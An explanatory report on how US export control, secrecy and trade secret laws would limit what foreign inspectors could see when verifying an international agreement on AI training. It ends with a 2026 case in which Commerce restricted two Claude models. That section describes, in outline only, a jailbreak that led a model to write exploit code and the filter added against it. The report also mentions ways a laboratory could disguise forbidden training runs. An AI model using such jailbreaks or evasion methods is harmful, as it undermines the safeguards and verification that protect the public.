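# Export controls, secrecy laws and trade secret law as barriers to foreign inspection of AI

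## What would foreign inspectors of AI need to see, and which laws apply?

Most countries restrict what their companies and officials may show to foreigners. Export controls cover goods and technology with military uses, secrecy laws cover information that bears on national security, and trade secret law protects information that a business keeps secret for commercial reasons. Legislators wrote nearly all of these laws without AI in mind, but they affect a proposal that researchers have worked on since about 2023, in which governments would agree on limits to advanced AI and foreign inspectors would check that everyone complies. To do this properly, inspectors would need to see things that the host country's law may forbid foreigners to see.

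No agreement of this kind exists yet. The United States and China have so far agreed only on a channel for handling AI incidents, which ABC News reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026), and on an understanding between their presidents that AI should not launch major military strikes on its own. Udinmwen noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither side has explained how that understanding will work. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, drafted an agreement under which a coalition led by the two countries would restrict the scale of AI training. Verification is a key part of the draft because the parties do not trust each other. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, expect that arrangements both countries can accept will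 need more research, testing and talks with the public authorities concerned.

Suppose an international agreement capped the size of training runs, the long computations in which AI models learn from data. A Chinese inspector at a laboratory in California, or an American one at a laboratory in Beijing, asks for proof that last spring's run stayed under the cap. The laboratory answers that the run took 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, well below the limit. Even an honest figure may not match what the hardware did. Scher and Thiergart (2024) point out in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that chips often repeat operations to save memory, so a run declared at 10²⁵ operations may have used 1.5 × 10²⁵. A laboratory that was cheating could pass off other work as repeated operations. The inspector would therefore want to see much more than the declared figure.

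### What a check would expose

The chips are the easiest thing to show. In the low-technology scheme that Scher and Thiergart describe, each country declares its AI data centres and keeps a registry of chips' owners and locations. Inspectors then visit, check a random sample and perhaps install cameras. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as deployable now, though too labour-intensive to give continuous coverage. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) classes on-site inspection as invasive. It classes remote video as relatively invasive, but only during setup.

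In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) regard records of chip ownership as less sensitive than records of chip use, and note that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. But inspectors who want to rely on security features inside the chips may need to compare a physical chip with its design files, which chip designers guard far more closely than a list of chip locations.

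Counting chips also doesn't show what they were used for. A laboratory can offer to show this through a kind of bookkeeping called compute accounting. Ten thousand chips provide 240,000 chip-hours a day. If the inspector can confirm that permitted work filled nearly all of those hours, too few remain for a forbidden run. The difficulty is in confirming this. In one thorough method that Scher and Thiergart discuss, the laboratory keeps a transcript of each training run with everything needed to repeat it: code, training data, settings, the random seed, and snapshots of the model at intervals. The inspectors re-run short segments in a data centre that both sides trust and check whether the results match.

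Those snapshots consist of model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model without paying to train it. Scher and Thiergart think that in some futures weights and code will be among a government's most sensitive information, akin to the location of its nuclear weapons. Losing the weights may be worse than revealing a weapon's location, because an inspector who leaves with a copy has the model itself.

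Some rules would require inspectors to examine the training data even if nobody doubted the size of the training run. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) gives the example of an agreement that limits computer code to 5 per cent of a model's training data. Checking compliance would mean identifying the data and sorting it into code and everything else. Baker and colleagues would also have laboratories declare usage data, meaning what users typed and what the model replied, which would affect the privacy of people who don't know about the inspection.

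An inspector can test a running model without seeing its weights, by typing questions and reading the answers. Evaluators call this black-box access. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, distinguishes it from grey-box and white-box access, in which an evaluator sees some or all of the model's inner workings. But Scher and Thiergart warn that a good test may require fine-tuning (further training of the model) or a look at its internals. The inspector also has to know that the model being tested is the one the laboratory really uses. For both reasons, the inspector may still need access to the weights.

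Interviews with staff need no new technology, but it is hard to limit what they reveal. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google DeepMind's Gemini. Any of these people might know of a violation, but they all also know things unrelated to one. Baker and colleagues therefore propose limiting the questions to a narrow scope that both sides agree on beforehand.

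Engineers are looking for ways to prove compliance while revealing less. A laboratory could put its weights and code into a secured computing cluster that outputs little more than "pass" or "fail". Or it could limit the bandwidth between groups of, say, 128 chips so tightly that the groups cannot train a large model together, and an inspector could check the cabling without reading any code. Scher and Thiergart think existing equipment is enough to limit the bandwidth, but that most other methods need years of research. Baker and colleagues expect states to be able to circumvent the hardware-based methods until that research makes substantial progress. In the meantime, inspectors who are allowed to read the code would not need a device to infer what it does. An agreement reached soon would therefore depend heavily on people reading documents and asking questions, which the laws restrict.

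### Who is asking

A laboratory may commit a crime by showing a file to one visitor but not to another, depending largely on the visitor's nationality and employer.

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes an International AI Agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear material and facilities. The last of the proposal's five phases would be trial inspections of data centres. The agency's staff would work for no single government, but each would still have a nationality. Under US export law, a company that reveals controlled technology to a foreigner on American soil has exported it to the foreigner's home country, and a tour or a conversation can be enough to reveal it. Unless the law makes an exception, showing such technology to a Chinese engineer who works for the agency would therefore be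 an export to China. Chemical weapons inspectors work in the United States under a provision that exempts their inspections from laws that would otherwise obstruct them.

Officials of a rival state are the hardest case, since their own government may want the information for reasons unrelated to the agreement. Inspections by rivals do have a precedent in nuclear arms control, where the United States and the Soviet Union verified each other's arms directly through national institutions. Baker and colleagues describe decades of practice in which escorts stayed with the inspectors throughout. Escorts can keep inspectors out of areas they shouldn't enter, but they can't take back information an inspector has already read.

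An allied government's testing institute usually gets access by invitation. The UK AI Security Institute, for instance, piloted confidential safety evaluations with the developer Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined. The laboratory and the institute agree on how much the testers may see. US export law also has some standing permissions that favour close allies. Belfield lists eleven members of the international network of such institutes, and China is not among them.

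A foreign regulator does not need an invitation, because it can fine a company or bar it from a market. The European Union's AI Office has this power over American developers that sell in Europe. It may demand documents that a US rule forbids the company to hand over, and no inspection treaty exists to settle the conflict. Belfield also lists the AI Office as a testing institute, so the same staff may act as colleagues in one case and enforcers in another.

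Domestic auditors face fewer legal barriers than foreign inspectors. American laboratories have agreed to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026, as Stan reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (2026). Showing an American laboratory's code to an American auditor is not an export, though it raises questions of confidentiality and perhaps of security clearance.

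### The four families of law

Export controls depend on what the item is and who receives it. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which govern civilian items and "dual-use" items that also have military uses. Some items need a licence before a foreigner may receive them. "Export" includes revealing technology to someone as well as shipping goods.

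Classification and state secrets laws protect information whose disclosure could harm the state. In the United States, classified information is information that the government has formally restricted to people with clearance. China's equivalent, the state secret, is information on national security and interests that only a limited group may know for a set time. A commercial laboratory may hold very little of either unless it works for the armed forces or shares a site with them. This is one reason Scher and Thiergart advise building AI data centres away from sensitive military installations.

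Data-export rules restrict transfers of personal data, or other data a government considers sensitive, to foreign countries or foreign persons. Letting a foreigner look at the data on a screen can count as a transfer.

A trade secret is information that has commercial value because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. A government can decide by itself to license an export or declassify a document, but it cannot simply consent to disclosing trade secrets on a company's behalf. It has to persuade the company or find a legal power to compel it.

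| Thing shown | Why an inspector wants it | Laws it may touch |
|---|---|---|
| Chips, with records of their owners and locations | To confirm that no computing power is missing | Trade secrets; classification or state secrets at military sites; export control if the check extends to chip designs |
| Training code | To see what the run did | Export control; trade secrets; classification or state secrets in government projects |
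| Training data and user data | To check for forbidden material | Data-export rules; trade secrets; state secrets or classification for government data; possibly export control |
| Model weights | To repeat part of the run, or to test the model fully | Export control; trade secrets; classification or state secrets in government projects |
| Answers from a running model | To measure dangerous abilities | Export control or secrecy law if the answers contain restricted technical information; trade secrets if they reveal how the model works |
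| Staff interviews | To find out whether the laboratory's account holds together | Any of the four, depending on what the staff disclose |

Several of these entries are open to argument, including the one on training data. *America Must Protect Its Training Data* (Dagher, 2026) argued that US policymakers can use existing law to stop American firms from selling training data to Chinese laboratories. If that is right, the same law might also apply to an inspector who reads the data without buying it.

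### Why a treaty does not remove these laws

Even if a government has promised by treaty to admit inspectors, it can in principle still punish the people who let them in, because the treaty obligation and the penalties come from different bodies of law.

Under Article 27 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties of 1969*, a party "may not invoke the provisions of its internal law as justification" for failing to perform a treaty. Article 46 makes a narrow exception where a state's consent to the treaty plainly broke a fundamental domestic rule on who may conclude treaties. China is a party to the Convention. The United States signed it but never ratified it, though the US government accepts much of it as customary law. So if the United States promised China access by treaty and a laboratory refused because export rules forbade it, China could fairly complain of a breach. The export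 rules would still apply, and a manager who showed the inspector controlled code without a licence could face penalties under them.

In American law, a self-executing treaty becomes federal law on ratification. A non-self-executing treaty binds the country internationally, but American courts cannot enforce it until Congress passes a statute. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Medellin v. Texas* (2008). José Medellín was a Mexican citizen on death row in Texas, and the authorities had not told him of his right to contact his consulate. Mexico brought a case to the International Court of Justice, which found that the United States had broken its treaty obligations and owed prisoners like him a review. President George W. Bush issued a memorandum ordering the states to treat that decision as binding, but Texas refused. The Supreme Court rejected Medellín's claims that the decision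 and the memorandum each bound Texas, by six votes to three according to Oxford University Press's summary of the case. According to the American Society of International Law (ASIL), the Court reasoned that the treaties behind the international ruling were not self-executing and that Congress had not implemented any of them by statute. The president's memorandum could not make the ruling enforceable without such a statute. Texas executed Medellín that August, while the United States still had an international duty to review his case.

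An AI treaty could take effect as U.S. domestic law without further legislation, depending on its wording. The Supreme Court looks to a treaty's text to decide whether the president who negotiated it and the senators who approved it meant it to have that effect. In the UN Charter, each member "undertakes to comply" with the international court's decisions, and the majority in *Medellín* read those words as a promise of future political action. A treaty in which the parties merely undertake to admit AI inspectors would probably be read the same way, so its drafters would have to use more direct wording or rely on Congress to pass implementing legislation.

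A president may already have the power to allow inspections under some of these laws. Congress has authorised the executive to grant export licences, and officials decide what to classify and whom to clear, so the government could license a visit and declassify what the visitor will see. A president has less power over trade secrets, because federal and state statutes protect information that belongs to someone other than the government.

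## When does showing AI technology to a foreigner count as a US export?

Showing a file to a foreigner may not be an export, may be an export that needs no licence, or may be an export that needs a licence from the US government. The answer depends on what the file contains, whether its contents are already public, what the visitor learns from it, which country the visitor counts as coming from, and who employs the visitor.

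### What kind of thing is it?

Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 734*, which defines the scope of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), sending or taking any item out of the United States is an export. Releasing "technology" or source code to a foreign person inside the country is also an export, called a deemed export. A foreign person is, broadly, anyone other than a US citizen, a permanent resident or someone with refugee protection, and the term also covers foreign companies and governments.

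Hardware is therefore fairly easy to show. Shipping an AI chip to Beijing is an export, but letting a Chinese visitor look at the chip in California is not, unless the visitor can see from it how to make or use the chip. For software, the definition of a deemed export includes source code, which programmers write and can read, but not object code, the converted form that machines run and people can hardly read.

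The EAR defines "technology" narrowly, as information necessary to develop, produce or use an item, or to do related work such as installing or repairing it. A chip's design files clearly qualify. A list of data centre addresses or a record of electricity use probably doesn't, because nobody needs it to build or run anything. The EAR doesn't cover information that isn't technology, apart from some rules on foreign boycotts. If that reading is right, export law would let inspectors see much of the data used in compute accounting, such as the number of chips, their owners and the hours they ran.

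An inspector who types questions into a running model is receiving a service. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2016) confirmed that the EAR does not control services as such, apart from certain help with weapons and work on items involved in a violation. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, reports that BIS advised in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing capacity over a network was not subject to the EAR. BIS also advised that foreigners could use software on an American server without an export taking place, as long as they couldn't download it and received no code, licence key or controlled technology. Black-box testing fits that description well. But if the model's answers explained how to manufacture a controlled item, they might themselves be controlled technology.

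### Is it already public?

Nearly everything in the United States is subject to the EAR unless an exclusion applies. The most useful exclusion covers published information and software, meaning anything the public can obtain without restrictions on sharing it further. A developer that posts its model weights online for anyone to download has published them, and a Chinese inspector may examine them as freely as anyone else. The exclusion doesn't cover the training code and data that the developer kept private.

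Fundamental research is also outside the EAR. BIS defines it as research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results researchers ordinarily publish and share widely, and for which they have accepted no proprietary or national security restrictions. Commercial laboratories can do such research, since BIS dropped most distinctions between universities and companies in 2016. But results become subject to the EAR once a laboratory decides to keep them proprietary, as leading developers do with most of their training code and weights.

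Showing this material to inspectors doesn't publish it, because a laboratory would want them to promise confidentiality, and that promise restricts further sharing. The material therefore stays within export law, and stronger confidentiality terms make this clearer. The EAR excludes "non-proprietary system descriptions", so an operator could probably explain in outline how its data centre works without further analysis of the export rules.

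### Has the visitor learned anything?

A deemed export requires a release, which under the EAR occurs when a foreign person's "visual or other inspection" of an item reveals technology or source code, or when someone shares either with a foreign person in speech or writing. An interview with a training engineer can therefore release as much technology as looking at her screen.

Letting a foreigner inspect an item releases technology only if the inspection "reveals" it. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) explained in 2016 that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily enough to release the technology needed to develop or produce it. A visitor who walks past a server, for example, probably learns nothing that matters. Merely potential access is not a release either, so having a badge to the server room doesn't count if the visitor never uses it. BIS set no limit on how long visitors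 may look or how many pages they may read. A chip designer might learn more from a short look inside an opened server than a diplomat would from a whole day, so the same tour could be a release for some members of a delegation but not for others.

Because the rules focus on what a visitor learns, inspectors can also lawfully hold evidence that they cannot yet read. Sending or storing unclassified technology abroad is not an export if the owner encrypts it from end to end to a high standard, gives no third party the means to decrypt it, and does not deliberately store it in a country under a US arms embargo. Access to the encrypted file is not a release. A laboratory could therefore store an encrypted copy of its training transcript with a custodian in Switzerland and keep the key. The transcript is the record that Scher and Thiergart want inspectors to re-run in part. The laboratory could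 not use this rule to store the copy in Beijing, because China is under such an embargo. If the laboratory later handed over the key, knowing that it would open controlled technology, it would need the same permission as for handing over the technology.

### Which country does the visitor count as coming from?

A release inside the United States counts as an export to the visitor's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. An engineer born in Shanghai who later became a Canadian citizen counts as Canadian. If she then becomes a permanent resident of the United States, she is no longer a foreign person, so a release to her is not a deemed export and needs no deemed export license. Four commenters on the draft of the 2016 rule raised issues with deemed exports, particularly the difficulty of establishing whether someone has permanent residency in a foreign country. BIS agreed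 that the comments had merit but judged the issues too complex to settle in that rule.

An international inspection agency could use this rule to choose inspectors whose most recent nationality raises the fewest licensing problems. But China would be unlikely to accept an agency that kept Chinese citizens away from the important files.

The rule also applies outside the United States. If an Indian inspector reads controlled American chip documentation at a data centre in Malaysia, the release counts as a re-export from Malaysia to India. The Bureau of Industry and Security has exemptions for such cases, but several cover only employees of the organisation that holds the technology, so they would not cover an inspector. Complying with a foreign regulator's order does not relieve a laboratory of its duties under the EAR.

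### Does that country need a licence?

An item can be subject to the EAR and still need no licence. To check whether it needs one, an exporter looks up its code on the Commerce Control List. Advanced AI chips fall under 3A090 and computers containing them under 4A090. The letter A marks finished hardware, D marks software and E marks technology, so the technology for making those chips falls under 3E001. Items that are subject to the EAR but not on the list are labelled EAR99. An ordinary civilian in China can usually receive an EAR99 item without a licence.

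For 22 months the list also had an entry for model weights. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which commentators call the AI Diffusion Rule, created entry 4E091 for the weights of closed models trained with 10²⁶ or more operations. BIS chose weights because outsiders can often find a model's basic architecture and supporting code in public documents, or work them out, but cannot produce the weights without thousands of advanced chips. It also feared that anyone who obtained the weights through a single theft could copy them anywhere.

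The rule required a licence to export covered model weights to any destination. BIS would presumptively approve applications for the United States' 18 favoured partners and presumptively refuse the rest, including those for China. The rule did not cover open-weight models, or closed models no more capable than the best open one, and it placed no new limits on using a model through an interface. So even under the strictest control on AI models that BIS has written into its general rules, a Chinese tester could have sent questions to a covered American model but would have needed a licence to receive its weights.

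BIS exempted employees of companies based in the United States or a partner country from the deemed-export rule. ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow*, a law firm's guide to the rule, specifies that they had to be "permanent regular employees". A Chinese citizen on the staff of an American laboratory could therefore have worked with the weights, but one visiting from a Beijing institute would have needed a licence to see them. Whether the exemption covered an international agency's staff might have depended on where the agency was based. The Netherlands, which hosts the chemical weapons inspectorate, was a partner country, but Austria, which hosts the IAEA, was not. BIS did not say whether an international organisation would count as an employer based in its host country.

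Companies never had to comply with the rule. The compliance deadline was 15 May 2025, and that month BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. The text stayed in the EAR, however, and the August 2026 edition still contained a provision extending US jurisdiction to certain weights trained abroad on controlled chips. BIS formally rescinded the framework in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026), another law firm's summary, confirms that the rescission removed 4E091.

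Advanced chips, the computers containing them, and related software and technology remain controlled. So do products under other entries that reach the same performance thresholds; their codes end in ".z". BIS also controls much of the equipment for making advanced chips. The list no longer has an entry for the weights of general-purpose AI models, and has none for their training data or ordinary training code. Much of this material is now probably EAR99, if it is subject to the EAR at all. BIS can still impose a licence requirement on a particular company by letter, as it did with Anthropic in June 2026.

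The rescission also reopened the question of whether weights are technology. BIS had classed them as technology by putting them in an E entry, so showing them to a foreigner could be a deemed export. Without the entry, a lawyer could argue that weights are closer to object code, since a machine runs them and a person can't read them. If that argument is right, a laboratory could show the weights to a foreign inspector in California without exporting anything, though sending them to China would still be an export.

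Most of the November rule concerns a different problem, Chinese companies' use of American chips in other countries' data centres. An exporter now needs a licence to supply advanced chips if it knows that a data centre will use them to provide more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to organisations based in China or another embargoed country. This measure combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. The threshold is equivalent to roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a model from 2022. The rule also covers a data centre that starts providing such access after it has received the chips.

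The operator of a data centre in a neutral country might need a licence to let a Chinese institute re-run parts of an American training run there, even to check compliance with a treaty, if the institute's access exceeded the threshold. A re-run on a few hundred chips would stay below the limit unless other Chinese customers used up the rest of it.

Chip technology is the most sensitive item on the list that an inspector might request. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for certain chips going to China, but that change applied to the chips, not the technology for making them. Some licence requirements for chip technology may not apply to a release inside the United States. BIS has sometimes exempted deemed exports, as it did for some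 employees in the rule on weights, so a laboratory would have to check the particular requirement before letting an inspector read the files.

### Who does the visitor work for?

Much of what an AI inspector would want to see is lightly controlled or absent from the export control list, but the restrictions can be completely different depending on who employs the visitor.

BIS keeps an Entity List of foreign organisations and people who need a licence to receive American items. For most Chinese organisations on the list, the requirement covers everything subject to the EAR, including EAR99 items. BIS added the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, one of China's best-known AI research institutes, in March 2025. A Chinese inspectorate that recruited technical experts from the country's leading institutes might therefore find that some of them were listed or worked for listed organisations.

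The list names the institute but usually not its staff, so an employee might argue that a release to her is not a release to her employer. That argument is weak if the institute sent her. The EAR's restrictions apply when a listed organisation is a party to the transaction, for instance as the end user, and if she will report back to the institute, it is the natural end user of what she learns. A cautious laboratory would apply for a licence before showing her even EAR99 code. Her argument would be stronger if she had left the institute for an international agency whose rules stopped her from passing anything back. In either case, a power record that isn't subject to the EAR needs no licence.

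Who owns an inspector's company may matter too. In September 2025 BIS extended the Entity List's restrictions to unlisted companies at least half owned by listed organisations, but it then suspended the change until 9 November 2026 (Federal Register, 2025). Unless BIS has extended the suspension, an inspector from such a company may now need a licence.

In 2021, the Bureau of Industry and Security implemented the part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that directs the president to control Americans' activities in connection with foreign military intelligence services. A related rule, § 744.22 of the EAR, appears in the Bureau's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses*. It prohibits anyone from exporting "any item subject to the EAR" without a licence if they know that it is going, even in part, to a military-intelligence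 user or use in one of the countries covered, which include China. Knowledge in the EAR includes awareness of a high probability, so a laboratory can't protect itself by avoiding obvious questions.

An officer from a Chinese military intelligence body would thus need a licence to read even routine proprietary code. A civilian institute does not count as a military-intelligence user merely because it is Chinese or state-owned. But the rule would also apply to the institute's engineer if the laboratory had good reason to think the institute would pass the code to a military intelligence body. Ordinary military organisations face a separate restriction, which for China covers only certain items.

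Americans are generally free to provide services, but BIS also restricts some activities by Americans that help foreign military intelligence, even when no controlled item is transferred. A laboratory could therefore need a licence to let a foreign military intelligence officer test its model through a keyboard, or to explain its power records to him.

This could be a serious problem for inspections by a rival government. Governments have used military staff in arms control before. For example, the American agency that inspected Soviet missile sites belonged to the Defense Department. If the Chinese delegation included intelligence officers, or American officials suspected that it did, the laboratory would have a legal reason to stop the visit. An AI agreement could deal with this by having both sides exchange lists of inspectors and their employers well in advance, so that objections were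 raised before the inspectors arrived.

### When arms rules apply

The State Department administers the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which cover weapons and other defence articles on the US Munitions List. When the ITAR applies to something, the EAR generally doesn't. An ordinary commercial model is unlikely to be a defence article, but the ITAR could apply if a laboratory builds a model for a weapon system or holds technical data from a defence contractor.

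The ITAR is stricter than the EAR about both people and services. *Commerce and State Departments Revise Technology Export Definitions*, a 2016 comparison by the law firm Hughes Hubbard, reports that the State Department counts every citizenship a person holds and any permanent residency, while BIS counts only the most recent. A Russian inspector who later also became a German citizen is German under the EAR but both Russian and German under the ITAR. The ITAR also controls services directly related to defence articles, so explaining how to use one can require permission even if the visitor sees no document. The two systems now treat releases more alike. According to Hughes Hubbard, the State Department no longer treats theoretical access as enough for a release and now asks, as BIS does, whether the visitor actually learned anything.

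The State Department has a policy of refusing ITAR licences for China. A laboratory that keeps defence work on the same servers as its commercial models could therefore make a Chinese inspection much harder to permit. Separating the two before an agreement took effect would be easier than doing so while inspectors waited.

### What a mistake costs and how long permission takes

Each wilful violation of the Export Control Reform Act can bring a criminal fine of up to $1 million and, for an individual, up to 20 years in prison. BIS can also impose civil fines without proving that the exporter knew the rules. These can reach $300,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. BIS can also bar a violator from exporting altogether, which might hurt an AI company with customers abroad far more than the fine. Given these risks and the many uncertain classifications,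 a company's lawyers have good reason to refuse a request that is probably lawful.

A company can reduce the uncertainty by asking BIS to classify an item or give an advisory opinion. If it needs a licence, BIS and the other departments that review applications are supposed to resolve them within 90 days or refer them to the president, though time spent waiting for more information may not count. That is too slow for an inspection on two days' notice, but licences usually last several years, so the government could approve named inspectors and types of material in advance. The EAR also has a licence exception for certain international inspectors, though it was not written for AI.

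### A visit to a data centre

In a hypothetical case, an engineer who works for the Chinese government and holds only Chinese citizenship visits a commercial data centre in Virginia. The operator does no defence work on the site and has received no letter from BIS. The likely answers depend on whether she works for a civilian ministry that is not on the Entity List or for a listed institute.

| What she sees | Civilian ministry | Listed institute |
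|---|---|---|
| A rack of AI chips, from the aisle | No export | No export |
| A power log | Probably no export, because the log is not technology | Probably no export, for the same reason |
| Chip design documents | An export that probably needs a licence | An export that needs a licence |
| Proprietary training code | An export that probably needs no licence | An export that needs a licence |
| Closed model weights | Probably no licence, and perhaps no export | Probably needs a licence, if showing them is an export |

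It is harder to say whether showing the rack counts as an export if the operator opens a server and lets the inspector study the boards, or if a technician explains how the parts fit together. The explanation could release technology that seeing the rack did not. The power log could raise a similar problem if it includes notes on how to tune the chips, so the operator would do better to show a record of only time and electricity use.

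The chip documents are the clearest problem, though the data centre may not have them. The chip's designer normally owns them and would have to take part in the inspection. The training code is easier to show to the ministry's engineer, as long as it is only for training a model. But programmers who tune software to a particular chip sometimes use confidential information from its manufacturer, and a file containing that information may need a stricter classification than the rest of the code.

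Although model weights are sensitive, the general export rules have probably restricted them less since November than the design of the chips used to train them. The engineer would learn almost nothing from seeing the weights on a screen, but a copy would be dangerous. Giving her one to take home would be an export whether or not the weights count as technology. Even then, the civilian ministry might not need a licence unless the operator knew of a forbidden use. BIS would very likely step in if a laboratory announced that it was about to hand over its best model, and it could impose a licence requirement by letter before the visit.

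If the engineer worked for Chinese military intelligence, the operator would need a licence for the code, probably for the weights, and perhaps for helping her at all. Whoever employs her, taking her notes home could also be an export. An exemption for deemed exports might let her read a chip document in Virginia without a licence, but if she copies its contents into a notebook and flies to Beijing with it, that is an ordinary export because the technology has left the United States.

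## What happened when the US restricted foreign access to two Claude models in 2026?

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export law to stop foreigners from using two AI models made by Anthropic. The restriction lasted 18 days. As Rozenshtein noted in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), the government had never before enforced export controls on access to a model. Before the restriction, black-box testing, in which an inspector only types questions and reads the answers, had looked like the form of inspection least likely to need a licence.

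### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the two share one underlying model. Fable 5 was for general use and had filters that blocked requests for potentially harmful help, especially with hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a small group of partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, alongside the US government and private testers, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

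At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an is-informed letter signed by the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. Such a letter tells one company that it needs a licence for a named item or transaction. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can use these letters to impose a requirement immediately, without publishing a rule or inviting comments. Rozenshtein points out that it had already used them to block sales of advanced chips to China. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic now needed a licence before exporting or transferring either model to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees in the United States.

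Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time. It therefore disabled both models for everyone, including Americans, late that Friday (Kahn, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, 2026). The public could not read the letter until Bloomberg published it four days later.

On 26 June, Lutnick sent a second letter exempting "certain trusted partners" and their foreign employees, along with Anthropic's own foreign employees, but only for Mythos 5. Anthropic then restored that model to a set of American organisations. On 30 June the government lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Lutnick wrote on X that officials had spent the two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with US interests (Bove, 2026).

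Not all foreign partners regained access to Mythos 5 at once. On 30 June Anthropic was still coordinating with the US government over access for more Glasswing partners, both American and foreign. In its announcement that day, Anthropic also promised US government evaluators earlier access to important new models, staff to work alongside them and a large allocation of computing power, but it made no such promise to foreign evaluators.

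### Two accounts of the jailbreak

The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. The researchers had found a jailbreak for Fable 5, meaning a way past the model's safeguards.

David Sacks, a former White House AI czar, publicly gave the government's side. According to Rozenshtein's summary, Sacks said that officials asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and turned to export controls only when it refused. Sacks described the jailbreak as enabling the "operability of a cyber weapon".

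Anthropic replied on 12 June that officials had described the evidence to it only orally. As the company understood it, the technique amounted to asking Fable 5 to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. This had revealed a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could find without a jailbreak.

By 30 June Anthropic had given a more detailed account, acknowledging that in one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic gave the same task to a range of other models, including its own cheaper Claude Haiku 4.5, and all of them produced the same demonstration. It nevertheless trained a new filter that blocks the technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but also refuses harmless requests more often.

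Those comparisons come from Anthropic, which wanted the order lifted, but they have some outside support. More than 80 cybersecurity leaders signed an open letter arguing that the models were only an incremental advance over their rivals, including a Chinese model that anyone can use. If they are right, the order took little away from foreign hackers. Some observers suspected a political motive, because the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities and Anthropic was fighting the Pentagon in court over a separate blacklisting.

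An export order was an awkward way to deal with a jailbreak, since a jailbreak works just as well for an American. But export law let the government act within hours, and the government had no licensing system for AI models to use instead. Rozenshtein concluded that Congress would have to create one if the government wanted to switch models on and off. The order is worrying for inspectors because it would have cut off a foreign tester who had done nothing wrong, over a dispute that had nothing to do with inspection.

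### Did Anthropic export anything by answering questions?

Commerce cited two legal provisions. The first, § 744.22 of the EAR, lets BIS tell a company that it needs a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach a military-intelligence user or use in certain countries, including China and Russia. Because the rule covers any item subject to the EAR, the models did not have to be on Commerce's control list. The second, 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), is part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and authorises interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.

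Neither provision fits the restriction easily. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave BIS some factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence services. But § 744.22 concerns particular countries, and the firm knew of no precedent for using it to require a licence for every foreign person. Commerce did not explain in the letter which military-intelligence uses it was worried about, or why a civilian from an allied country such as Canada posed the same risk as a Russian officer.

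A more basic objection was that letting a foreigner use a model does not "release" it. Commerce's letter covered both "sending or taking" the models out of the country and the "release of the model" to a foreigner, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*. A release has to reveal technology or source code, but someone who uses Fable 5 sends a prompt over the internet and gets an answer back without seeing the weights, architecture or code. On this view, Commerce could have required a licence to ship the model to Toronto but not to let someone there use it.

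BIS's own guidance supports the critics. Mayer Brown notes that companies had relied widely on BIS advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which left remote access outside the rules, and that these opinions were still on the BIS website in June 2026. An agency can change its advice, but doing so in a confidential letter to one company is harder to defend while the old advice remains public.

Critics also point to the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would extend export law to cover foreigners' access to controlled items over a network. They argue that Congress would not need to grant BIS this power if BIS already had it. The House of Representatives passed the bill 369 to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*.

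The vote is good evidence of how legislators understood the law, but it doesn't prove that the power was missing, because Congress sometimes legislates to remove doubt. The Senate sponsors of a matching bill wrote only that the 2018 act "does not explicitly address" remote access (Office of Senator Dave McCormick, *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act*, 2025).

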